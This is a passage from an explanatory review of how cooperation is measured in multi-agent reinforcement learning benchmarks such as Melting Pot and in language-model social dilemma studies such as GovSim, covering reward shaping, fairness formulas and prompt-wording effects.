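This group's sustainability hardly counts as learned cooperation. It came largely from incompetence at first, much like the random agent's high score in Food Sustainability, and later from conflict. In another experiment, only one of twelve agents could tag. It took over a territory, kept the others out, and harvested sustainably there. Perolat and colleagues also found more inequality on maps where agents could shut one another out.

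### A test with strangers

Agents that train together may learn to get along only with each other. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) introduces a test suite designed around this problem. The physical part of a world, such as its map, objects and rules, is called the substrate. Developers can train the agents under test, called the focal population, in the substrate for as long as they like. In the test, these agents share the substrate with a background population of pre-built bots they have never met. A substrate and a background population together make a scenario.

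In some scenarios, most players are focal agents and a few are visiting bots. In others, the focal agents are the visitors and must cope with the bots' behavior. The 2021 version also has a mode with no bots, in which every player follows a copy of the same policy, to show what would happen if everyone behaved that way. By 2022, the suite had grown to over 50 substrates and 250 scenarios.

The developers train the bots with reinforcement learning too, but can reward the bots for any event in the game world. For instance, to get a bot that cleans the river only when others do, they train separate behaviors and connect them with a short script. The developers therefore choose how cooperative the bots are, as with the agents behind a Schelling diagram.

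The main score is the focal population's average return. If a scenario has $N$ players, of whom $m$ are focal, and $c_i$ is 1 for a focal player and 0 for a bot, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\mathbb{E}[R_i]$$

To make scenarios comparable, the developers rescale this score so that the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. They expected the worst to be a random agent and the best to be an "exploiter", an agent that trains directly on the test scenario to maximize its own return.

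In one Melting Pot cooking scenario, the random agent scored highest because it stayed out of the way of a competent bot, while the trained agents interfered. In Coins, a two-player game about picking up colored coins, the random agent did so badly that every trained agent seemed good by comparison. When Agapiou and colleagues looked at the agents' behavior, they found that none had learned to cooperate.

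### Exploiting the hosts

The formula leaves out the bots' returns, so a focal population can raise its score at their expense. In Coins, for example, each player has a color. A player gets 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points. In one scenario, the bot always cooperates by collecting only coins of its own color.

Suppose 50 coins of each color appear. If the focal player also sticks to its own color, both players earn 50. If it also takes half of the bot's coins, it earns 75, while the bot gets 25 points for its remaining coins and loses 50 in penalties, ending with −25. The focal player's score rises by half even though the combined score falls from 100 to 50. Agapiou and colleagues say that the focal agent maximizes its score here by defecting. In four other Coins scenarios, the bot retaliates, and the best policy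 is to cooperate.

Clean Up has similar cases. In one, two visitors join five bots that keep cleaning as long as they see enough others cleaning. According to the guide, once the cleaning has started, the visitors "can safely free-ride". In another, three visitors join four altruistic bots that clean the river even if the visitors only eat. Visitors who help get a lower score. Agapiou and colleagues have a fair defense in this case, because the bots do all the necessary cleaning and rarely eat, so the group is better off if the visitors take the apples. That defense doesn't work for Coins, where the thefts reduce the group's total.

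The score also ignores distribution within the focal population. Returns of 97, 1, 1 and 1 score the same as four returns of 25. Agapiou and colleagues acknowledge this for a version of Commons Harvest in which an agent can guard a room full of apples. Taking turns might yield as much fruit with less inequality, but it wouldn't improve the score. Agapiou and colleagues had never seen agents learn to do it on their own. In the open version, they recommend zapping bots that harvest unsustainably, before those bots ruin a patch. An evaluator who counted beam use as aggression, as in Gathering, would therefore penalize the agents that protect the commons.

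The designers chose their score to compare training methods. One advantage is that it means the same thing in every world, from team sports to shared kitchens. The total return of all players would not, because it is always zero in a game where one side's gain is the other's loss. Another advantage is that a method can't score well just because its agents have adapted to one another. For practical applications, the designers suggest additional measures, including the bots' average return and how equally the bots share it. They say that effects on the bots may indicate how trained agents would affect people.

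Which agents look best depends on the measure. Leibo and colleagues trained some agents on their own returns and others, which they called prosocial, on the group's average return. The prosocial agents did worse overall on the main score, partly because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors could exploit them. But on average, the bots earned more when playing with prosocial agents. Both results had exceptions. In Clean Up, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random, and in some of the most collaborative worlds they never learned the task, so they were poor partners as well. Their lower scores therefore reflect difficulty in learning as well as willingness to cooperate, because a shared reward makes it harder for an agent to learn which of its own actions helped.

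### Melting Pot in 2025 and 2026

Many researchers now use Melting Pot to test learning methods and treat prosocial behavior as a side issue, if they consider it at all. *Metric-Gradient Projection for Stable Multi-Agent Policy Learning* (2026) reports normalized returns in three Melting Pot worlds. In Clean Up, the paper's new method scores 100%, MAPPO, a standard method, scores 86.2%, and the weakest method scores 0%. The best method in each world gets exactly 100% and the worst exactly 0%, so the returns seem to be scaled between the worst and best methods. They don't measure how clean the river was or who cleaned it.

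Other studies use Melting Pot's worlds for different purposes. *One Policy, Infinite NPCs* (2026) uses Commons Harvest, Clean Up and a prisoner's dilemma world to test whether video-game characters keep distinct personalities. *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) trains agents in five worlds and tests them in a sixth, whereas Melting Pot was designed to test agents with unfamiliar partners in a familiar world. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) is closer to that design and uses one Melting Pot world to test how well agents work with unfamiliar partners.

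One reason to use other environments is that training in Melting Pot takes over 1,000 processors or a great deal of time, according to Guo, Shi and colleagues, who also point out that the code for its original baseline agents isn't public. Training in SocialJax is at least 50 times faster. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSocialJax*, have since added hidden rules to Clean Up and Commons Harvest and given the games to language models. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) names Melting Pot as the benchmark closest to it in spirit, but replaces the pixel gridworlds with abstract states and continuous actions.

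Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026), in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, score a group of two agents that share a tree with 16 apples in a small world modeled on Commons Harvest. They track how much each agent eats, how many apples remain, how unequal the harvest is and how long agents go without food. They compare each of these with and without a disruption, then combine the results with a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest value. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a harmonic mean of 0.3, so three good results can't easily make up for one disastrous one. Researchers still have to decide which four results matter.

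*Molten Pot* extends the test with strangers to agents that learn from recordings and never act during training. It contains about a terabyte of recorded play from five Melting Pot substrates and 47 scenarios. Some tests keep the same partners throughout. Others mix recordings from all of a substrate's scenarios, so the agent must handle different partners without being told which kind it faces. Still others hold back certain social situations until the test. The four algorithms its developers tested had clear limitations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* (2026), announcing a talk on the benchmark by Claude Formanek of the University of Cape Town, says existing algorithms may earn high returns but often fail when the social dynamics shift. The shift can be as small as a partner that requires more cooperation before joining in.

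## What do agents learn when altruism or fairness is written into the reward?

Leibo and colleagues used Melting Pot to test prosocial agents trained on the group's average return, so each agent earned points whenever a partner ate an apple. Designers have also penalized agents for unequal outcomes, or rewarded them for keeping another agent's options open. Agents with such rewards often cooperate, but because the designer has given them a reason to, a high cooperation score is harder to interpret.

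### A share of the other player's points

The simplest method mixes the two players' payoffs. If $w$ is the weight on the other player's payoff, the agent's reward is

$$U = (1-w)\,r_{\text{own}} + w\,r_{\text{other}}$$

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agent now earns:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 5*w* |
| You defect | 5 − 5*w* | 1 |

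Cooperating earns more reward than defecting against a cooperator when *w* is above 0.4, and against a defector when *w* is above 0.2. An agent with *w* = 0.5 therefore cooperates whatever its partner does, but it is still maximizing its own reward, as a selfish agent does.

Between the two thresholds, the agent does the opposite of what its partner does. With *w* = 0.3, it earns 3.5 for defecting against a cooperator and 3 for cooperating, so it defects. Against a defector, it earns 1.5 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, so it cooperates. When two such agents play each other, one can end up always cooperating and the other always defecting. An evaluator who counted cooperative moves would score them at 100% and 0%, although both have the same *w*.

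The thresholds also depend on the game's payoffs. If the temptation payoff is 4 instead of 5, both thresholds are 0.25, so the agent with *w* = 0.3 always cooperates. *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (2023) defines a game's self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that players can keep while cooperation remains the best choice for everyone. This level is 0.6 when the temptation payoff is 5 and 0.75 when the payoff is 4.

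### What does watching the agent add?

In a matrix game, anyone who knows *w* and the payoffs can calculate what a competent agent will do, so its cooperation only confirms that it is competent. Gridworld experiments are more informative, because nobody can calculate in advance whether an agent will learn to clean a river.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, measured the self-interest level of Commons Harvest and Clean Up by experiment. Each of the $N$ agents keeps a share $s$ of its own return and divides the rest equally among the others:

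$$R'_i = s R_i + \frac{1-s}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

Seven agents first trained on their own points alone. The experimenters then lowered *s* in steps and continued the training. In Commons Harvest, the group averaged 295 points per episode at *s* = 0.33 and 540 at *s* = 0.29. In Clean Up, the total stopped improving at about *s* = 0.25. Because the rest of the weight is split among six partners, an agent's own apple at *s* = 0.29 still counts about two and a half times as much as an apple eaten by any one partner.

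After this training, one agent in Clean Up cleaned full-time. It picked no apples but received a share of every apple the others picked.

Training history matters as well as the reward. Willis and colleagues also put together agents that had only trained alone. These agents learned to cooperate even when they kept slightly more than the threshold share, though they took longer.

Inferring *w* from behavior is even harder. In Externality Mushrooms, another Melting Pot world, a red mushroom gives 1 point to the agent that eats it, while a green one gives 2 points divided among all five agents. Willis and colleagues found that even a purely selfish agent does better by eating green, although it earns less at first. Each mushroom eaten makes more of the same color grow, so the agent gains later when others eat the new green ones. Agents learned this only if they had trained with a gradually growing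 number of partners. Otherwise they ate almost only red mushrooms, so a low count of green ones reflected poor learning.

In *Generosity, Selfishness and Exploitation as Optimal Greedy Strategies for Resource Sharing*, Mazzolini and Celani (2019) prove that players who want only food for themselves can still do best by sharing it. In their model, based on vampire bats, one of two players finds food each round and either splits it equally or keeps a larger part, say three quarters. A player that gets less than half becomes too weak to find food. If each is equally likely to be the finder, both should split equally whenever they expect to play more than two rounds, because each may later depend on the other's catch.

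If one player finds the food 80% of the time and the game is expected to last about 2.7 to 3.5 rounds, their formulas instead have the frequent finder keep three quarters of what it finds, while the other player splits its food equally to keep its provider healthy. An observer who counted equal splits would call the exploited player generous and the other selfish, although the two players have identical aims.

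### Envy and guilt

Inequity aversion penalizes an agent for differences between its own reward and the rewards of others. Hughes and colleagues took the formula from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt:

$$U_i = r_i - \frac{\alpha}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i, 0) - \frac{\beta}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j, 0)$$

The α term is a simple model of envy that lowers the agent's reward when others have more, and the β term is one of guilt that lowers it when others have less.

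In the prisoner's dilemma, an inequity-averse agent with β = 0.5 that defects against a cooperator earns 5 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, so it prefers to cooperate and earn 3. An agent with a mixed reward and *w* = 0.5 gets the same rewards for these choices, so a test that used only cooperative partners would give both agents the same score. Against a defector, the mixed-reward agent cooperates, but the inequity-averse agent defects, since cooperating would earn it 0 or less and defecting earns 1.

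Agents in a gridworld eat apples at different moments, so comparing their rewards at any single step would give mostly noise. Hughes and colleagues therefore compare running totals in which older rewards count for progressively less, and every agent can see everyone's total. They tested groups of five and got their best results with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

Guilt worked well in Clean Up, where two of the five agents cleaned consistently and the group's return was high. Envy didn't help there. In Commons Harvest, guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent was enough to make the harvest sustainable. Agents in these versions can fine each other with a beam that takes 1 point from the user and 50 from the target. The envious agent fined those that took too many apples, and the group lost a large amount of reward to fines. The high sustainability score in this experiment came from policing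 by an agent that got no reward for anyone else's welfare.

The benefit disappeared when the experimenters delayed the penalties. Overharvesting normally rewards an agent immediately and does its damage much later, so the agent has trouble connecting the two. Hughes and colleagues conclude that an important function of the penalties is to help agents learn this connection. They also concede that guilty agents are easy to exploit, and that guilt produces cooperation only if most of the group has it.

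The same paper includes a simpler test modeled on the dictator game, a game where one person decides how much money to give a stranger. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and all the apples are in the left one. The left agent can press a button that sends its uneaten apples to the other room. Selfish agents had no reason to press it, and didn't. Guilty agents pressed it significantly more often, even though they could only lose apples by doing so. In another version, envious agents pressed a button that destroyed a richer neighbor's apples, even though they gained no apples themselves.

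### Fairness as an angle

Psychologists use the term social value orientation for a person's preferences about dividing resources with others. *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2023) explains that reinforcement learning researchers use the same term for a formula that changes an agent's reward. So an agent's designer sets its orientation, whereas psychologists have to infer a person's.

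McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express it as an angle. If $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other agents, then

$$\theta = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right), \qquad U_i = r_i - v\,\left|\theta^{\text{target}} - \theta\right|$$

where $v$ is the weight of the penalty for missing the target. The angle is 0° if the agent has everything, 45° if it has as much as the others have on average, and 90° if it has nothing. Even an agent with a target of 90° still earns points for its own apples.

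McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. The table gives the group's total return, with equality in brackets, where 1 means identical rewards.

| Target angle | Commons Harvest variant | Clean Up |
|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |
| Varied, average 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |

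The agents with a target of 45° earned almost nothing in Clean Up. The angle depends only on the ratio of rewards, so one apple each satisfies the target as well as a hundred each. The 90° groups earned much more but shared it very unequally. Most of these agents did the work, while a few specialized in eating the apples, since someone has to take the reward even when everyone prefers that others have it.

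The comparison may favor the 90° groups somewhat, because McKee and colleagues chose $v$ for each world by testing which value gave altruistic groups the highest return. The varied groups still earned more than three times as much in Clean Up.

The researchers then looked at individual agents in one successful population per world. Agents with larger target angles cleaned more of the river and were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch. But the agents generally earned more for themselves than their targets called for.

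### More altruism, fewer apples

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) also found groups with a few eaters and many workers. They trained seven agents in Clean Up to maximize the group's total reward, and only two learned to pick apples. The group ate about 40 apples per episode, and the Gini coefficient was near 0.8.

Another seven trained on a sum of logarithms, a rule known as proportional fairness. If $V_j$ is the total reward that agent $j$ can expect, agent $i$ maximizes

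$$\log V_i + \alpha\sum_{j\neq i}\log V_j$$

Here α is the weight on the other agents and is unrelated to envy. Each additional apple counts for less, as with the coins in Pihlakas's gridworlds, so the rule favors agents that have few apples. With α = 1, this group shared its apples fairly evenly and ate about 120 per episode, about three times as many as the group that trained to maximize the total.

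When Xu and colleagues varied α, which sets how altruistic the reward is, full altruism gave the worst result and an α of 0.7 gave the best. They suspect the cause is the same learning problem that held back Melting Pot's prosocial agents, which also had a shared reward. Their method is still experimental, and the episodes lasted only 100 steps, but the result shows that a more altruistic reward can produce less of the behavior it was meant to encourage.

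The weight is also hard to interpret on its own. With the logarithmic rule, cooperation becomes a good reply to a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma when

$$\alpha > \frac{\log T - \log R}{\log R - \log S}$$

The payoffs must be positive. Adding 1 to each of the usual four payoffs gives a threshold of 0.29, and adding 10 gives 0.55. Adding a constant doesn't change the thresholds for a plain mixture.

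### Agents that start out unequal

Inequity aversion treats a gap in rewards as a sign that somebody has behaved badly. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) shows how this goes wrong when agents differ in ability or opportunity. In one example, two prisoners can each stay silent or betray the other, and the second has a prior conviction that adds five years in every outcome. If the first stays silent and the second betrays, the first serves three years and the second five. An inequity-averse reward then penalizes the first prisoner for being better off, even though the second exploited the first's silence.

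Demir and colleagues tested two such rewards in a version of Commons Harvest with ten agents, five earning 0.5 points per apple and five earning 1.5. With inequity aversion, the penalty for falling behind was so large that the low earners stopped moving, and the high earners ate the remaining apples. With social value orientation, the low earners selectively zapped the high earners, because removing them from play narrowed the gap.

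The proposed remedy is to compare how well each agent is doing relative to its own best and worst results:

$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}}$$

where $e_i$ is the agent's running total. Demir and colleagues also gave more influential agents a larger penalty weight and let agents learn about others' rewards only from those nearby. With these changes, the low earners took part in the harvest again and stopped singling out the high earners. In a version of Coins with unequal rewards, an inequity-averse pair with the same changes learned to leave each other's coins alone.

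However, rescaling can hide unequal outcomes. When both prisoners stay silent, one serves a year and the other six, but after rescaling they count as equally well off. That may be right if the extra years are deserved but wrong if they are bad luck, and whoever picks the formula has to decide which before training begins.

### Helping without knowing the goal

All these rewards require someone to know how many points the other agents are getting. Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, wanted a helper that could assist another agent, the leader, without knowing what the leader wants. Their helper's reward is the amount of choice the leader has, which they measure in three ways:

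- Discrete choice is the number of states the leader can reach in *n* steps.
- Entropic choice also takes account of how likely each state is. It is the entropy of the leader's state after *n* steps, so it is high when many outcomes are about equally likely.
- Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next move. It is 0 if the leader is certain to step left, and 1 bit if it is equally likely to step left or right.

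In the first experiment, a leader and a helper share a small gridworld. The leader's apple is behind a door that stays open only while the helper stands on a switch. The helper learned to stay on the switch only if it looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to the future. Otherwise, the leader never reached the apple.

In a foraging game, two agents have to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it. A helper rewarded only for the leader's immediate choice did about as well as one that received the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three helpers rewarded for the leader's choice protected it from three pursuers by getting in the way, and the pursuers caught the leader less often than when the helpers trained on the leader's reward. Franzmeyer and colleagues suggest this is because the leader's reward changes only when something goes wrong, while its choice changes at every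 step. In both games, the experimenters calculated the leader's choice directly from its policy, so these results don't show that a helper could estimate it by watching the leader.

The reported failure occurred when the leader's apple lay at the end of a narrow corridor. The door was always open, so the leader needed no help. A dead end offers few options, so a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance to keep the leader out. A longer look-ahead solved the problem. An earlier method, Assistance via Empowerment, succeeded in both rooms only with a look-ahead of exactly two steps.

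Immediate choice has another weakness. When a leader has a clear goal, its next move is predictable, so it has little immediate choice. If the helper took away the one apple the leader was heading for, the leader might start to wander, which would increase the helper's reward.

### More options for whom?

Giving one agent more options can also leave another with fewer. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) added a bystander to five-by-five gridworlds containing a helper and a user. They measured empowerment, or how much an agent's own moves affect where it ends up. A taxi passenger whose driver picks the route has little empowerment, even though the passenger may see the whole city.

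They compared each trained helper with a helper that acted at random, and counted the layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment with the trained helper. Each figure comes from 100 random layouts.

| What the helper can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to serve the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
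| Also freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The definition counts even small losses, so a helper with no systematic effect on the bystander could produce a figure near 50%. Only the 96% is therefore strong evidence of general harm. In those layouts, the helper repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander moved near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that the helper treated the bystander's movements as noise. In another case, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the helper left the bystander trapped because the user never needed to go there.

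In 106 layouts where the original helper had reduced the bystander's empowerment, a helper trained to empower both the user and the bystander increased it in 52% and made no significant difference in the rest. The user's reward fell significantly, however, so a score based on the user alone would rank the new helper lower.

### Is the score just the reward again?

If a designer rewards agents for their partners' apples and then counts those apples as evidence of altruism, the score largely repeats the reward. Hughes and colleagues similarly object that training agents on the group's total reward "assumes away the problem" of how altruism emerges in individuals. Their own agents have guilt only because the designers built it in, so the objection applies to them too, though less directly, since the guilt formula doesn't include the group's total.

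These experiments are defensible as tests of methods for producing cooperation, not as measures of character. Several of the methods failed. For example, equality targets left groups with almost nothing in Clean Up, and full altruism did worse than partial altruism. Because the methods can fail, the experiments can show that a given reward increases a group's harvest under given conditions. They also support the finding that varied groups can beat uniform ones, since the reward formula doesn't guarantee that result.

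Other claims are weaker. McKee and colleagues find that agents with larger target angles clean more, but this is mainly a check that the reward works as intended. Willis and colleagues call the self-interest level a metric of "players' propensity to cooperate", but the experimenters set the players' selfishness themselves, so the level describes the world and the training method. Hughes and colleagues say their results help explain how large-scale cooperation may emerge. The results show that inequity aversion can be enough to produce cooperation in these worlds, but other rewards can produce it too, so the results are weak evidence that people cooperate because they are averse to inequity.

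Franzmeyer and colleagues have the best answer to the charge of circularity, because they judge the helper by points it never receives. The helper could have increased the leader's choice without increasing the leader's reward, as it did at the corridor. Their claim holds that an agent can learn to help another without knowing the other's goal. Calling the helper altruistic is more doubtful, because it gives up nothing by standing on the switch. The experimenters could test this by giving the helper an apple to fetch on the other side of the room. Whether it stayed on the switch would then depend on how many points they assigned to the apple and to the leader's choice, so they would again be setting the weight *w*.

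## Do language models respond to a game's payoffs or to its description?

The designer of a reinforcement-learning agent sets its reward, and so knows how much weight that reward gives to other agents' points. Nobody sets such a weight for a language model. An experimenter describes the game to the model in words, and the model may respond to the payoffs or to the wording. If the payoffs explain its cooperation, its behavior should change when the payoffs change but not when the actions are renamed.

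### Three games in words

The dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give another, takes only a sentence or two to describe.

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) uses a public-goods game in which four players each receive 20 points per round and choose how many to put into a common pool. Each point in the pool gives every player 0.4 points, so it is worth 1.6 points to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 points. A player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 44.

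*Cooperate or Collapse* turned a commons game into a simulation called GovSim. Five copies of a model fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, learn what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons, but if the stock drops below 5 tons, the lake is dead. If $h(t)$ is the stock in month $t$ and $g = 2$ is the growth factor, the most the group can catch without shrinking the stock is

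$$f(t) = \max\{x : g\,(h(t) - x) \geq h(t)\}$$

The largest sustainable catch is half the stock, or 10 tons per agent when the lake is full. If each agent takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls to 80 tons, then to 40, and the third catch empties the lake.

The main measure is survival. A run survives if the stock lasts 12 months, and the survival rate is the share of runs that do. Agents that never fished would have a perfect survival rate, so GovSim also reports efficiency, the group's catch as a share of the 600 tons it could sustainably take in a year. Each model played 15 runs. These are some of the 2024 results:

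| Model | Survival rate | Average months | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 9.3 | 55.0% | 94.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 46.7% | 6.9 | 48.8% | 91.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 40.0% | 6.6 | 52.0% | 93.6% |
| Qwen-110B | 20.0% | 4.5 | 30.3% | 89.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 0% | 1.0 | 16.7% | 90.7% |

The Llama-3-70B agents took everything in the first month and divided it almost equally.

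*Cooperate or Collapse* attributes the failures mainly to poor foresight. When the models answered test questions on their own, none chose a sustainable catch more than 30% of the time, and their accuracy on those questions accounted for 92% of the variation in survival time between models. The better models overused the resource by 22% more when they couldn't communicate.

Another aid was a sentence in each agent's memory stating that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a given amount. Survival increased by four months on average. The paper calls this universalization, after the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But the sentence also gave the agents $f(t)$, the answer to a calculation that many of them got wrong, so the improvement may have come from having the correct number rather than from moral reasoning.

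Besides its fishing game, GovSim has a version with sheep on a pasture and one with factories on a river. The mathematics is the same in all three, yet the models did best with fish. This may be because the fishing story has only one quantity to track, while the pasture has both grass and sheep.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of the game, where each agent needs 7 units of fish per round to stay in. With a full-sized lake, 72.5% of groups still had at least one member after 12 rounds, and 52.5% got that far without anyone starving. When the lake shrank until it could supply only 28 of the 35 units the agents needed, only groups that could pass laws ever avoided starvation, and few of them did. These results can't be fairly compared with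 the 2024 scores because the need for food changes the game too much.

### Four explanations for a cooperative move

A model that leaves fish in the lake may have some regard for the other agents. It may have calculated that restraint pays. It may be continuing a familiar text, since accounts of overfishing and of the prisoner's dilemma are common in the writing that models learn from. Or its training as a helpful assistant may lead it to pick whichever action sounds considerate. These explanations make different predictions:

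| Explanation | New labels, same payoffs | New payoffs, same story | New partner each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regard for others | No change | Cooperates where it helps others enough, even at some cost | Little change |
| Calculation | No change | Chooses what pays best | Cooperates less, unless its reputation matters |
| Familiar text | Changes if the game becomes harder to recognize | Repeats the usual outcome | Repeats what players usually do with strangers |
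| Assistant training | Changes if one action sounds kinder | Keeps choosing the kind-sounding action | Little change |

More than one explanation can be true of the same model.

### New labels and new payoffs

Bin Tareaf tested twelve open-weight (publicly downloadable) models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Changing how the prompt presented the same information had a significant effect in 8 of 71 comparisons. Changing the prompt's content, for example by giving the agent a selfish personality or calling the two actions "acting fairly" and "exploiting", did so in 56 of 111.

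The first kind of effect was rarer but sometimes very large. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 in Llama 3.1. Neither regard for others nor calculation can explain this. A cooperation rate measured with only one order would partly reflect a preference for a position in the list.

Rehm found that wording had a large effect on newer models. The models voted on a law that would permanently remove one agent from the fishery, sometimes the voter itself. Rehm kept the law and ballot format the same but added different short notes, such as a reminder of the agent's duty to the community or advice to act in its own interest. Approval of the voter's own removal ranged from 2.5% to 91% depending on the note. The notes that mattered most under fatal scarcity made little difference when fish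 were plentiful, so the models were responding to the state of the lake as well as to the wording.

Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs of well-known games to separate memory from calculation. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide 100 points and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. Normally, both get nothing if the responder rejects it. In the altered version, the responder gets 40 points for rejecting, so it should turn down anything less. Only one model, a small one trained to reason, reliably rejected offers below 40. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which fits the human habit of rejecting offers below about a third of the total. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including one of 10 points.

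Bin Tareaf altered the prisoner's dilemma too, so that cooperating always earned the most points. Qwen3-32B cooperated in each of the first nine rounds, then defected in the final round of 32% of games. In the usual game, players often defect at the end because their partner can no longer retaliate. In the altered game, the model only lost points by defecting, so familiarity with the usual game explains its defections better than calculation does.

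In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a similar check with larger models. Claude 3.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o cooperated only about 60% of the time in a game where cooperating is always best, and their explanations often mentioned matching the other player. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated every time. The newer models seem much less likely to treat such a game as a dilemma.

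### New partners, and ways to sustain cooperation

People cooperate more with a partner they will meet again. In the human data used for comparison in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026), players cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% when partners changed every round. Gao and Raffo gave the same game to five small open models. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both versions. When partners changed, Gemma's cooperation rate fell only from 93% to 88%, and Phi's rose from 28% to 50%.

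The prompt told the models to maximize their points, so their constant cooperation with strangers is hard to explain as calculation. But each model seems to have played only one run of 100 rounds per version, and the changing partners also had no memory. The results are better evidence of a difference between these models and people than of the effect of changing partners alone.

Newer models react strongly to such changes. Tewolde and colleagues compared repetition with three other mechanisms that should, in theory, allow even selfish players to cooperate. With reputation, players change partners every round but can see a new partner's recent record. The other two are easiest to explain with the paper's prisoner's dilemma, in which the payoffs are T=3, R=2, P=1 and S=0:

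- A mediator plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it. Suppose it cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. Two players who delegate get 2 points each, and a player who backs out gets at most 1.
- A contract moves points between players. Suppose anyone who defects against a cooperator must pay the cooperator 2 points. The defector then ends up with 1 point and the cooperator with 2, so cooperating pays better whatever the other player does.

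The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. The scores below are averages over the paper's four games, on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 1 (everyone cooperates). The last column comes from a simulated population in which models that earned more became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
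| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | not calculated |
| Reputation, with earlier partners' records too | 0.23 | not calculated |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The instruction to maximize points stayed the same, so the rise from 0.07 to 0.80 is good evidence that these models respond to incentives. A model with a fixed habit of cooperating or defecting would not have changed so much.

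The reputation results fit less well with the idea that models calculate payoffs. Models cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no record yet. They also cooperated more when the game was likely to end sooner, although a good reputation is less valuable when fewer rounds remain. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that models may have trouble using long histories.

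### A pilot about stakes

Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *Same Method, Different Task*, argue that a model that learned to predict text has never had anything to gain or lose, so it can describe cooperation but has no interests of its own to set aside. They argue that putting payoffs in a prompt doesn't change this. Their pilot tested a smaller claim, that models behave differently when the consequences of a choice carry over to later rounds.

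The pilot used 540 agents, 180 each from Claude Sonnet 4.6, Llama 4 Maverick and Amazon Nova Pro. They played in groups of four for eight periods. In each period, an agent requested between 0 and 36 units from a shared store of materials. Each model had 60 agents in each of three conditions:

- With stated payoffs, the prompt explained that the materials would go to the agent's region for that period and that nothing carried over.
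- With persistent payoffs, each agent had a reserve of 50 units. Its requests added to the reserve, and running costs took away 20 units per period. An agent whose reserve reached zero was out for good.
- With narrative only, the prompt described the store but not what happened to the materials.

An agent with a reserve that takes $x$ units per period can last all eight periods only if

$$50 + 8x - 8 \times 20 \geq 0$$

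so it needs an average of at least 13.75 units. Many agents took less. Thirteen of the 60 Claude agents went insolvent, along with 15 Llama agents and 19 Nova agents. The insolvent Claude agents had taken 13.4 units on average, just short of what they needed.

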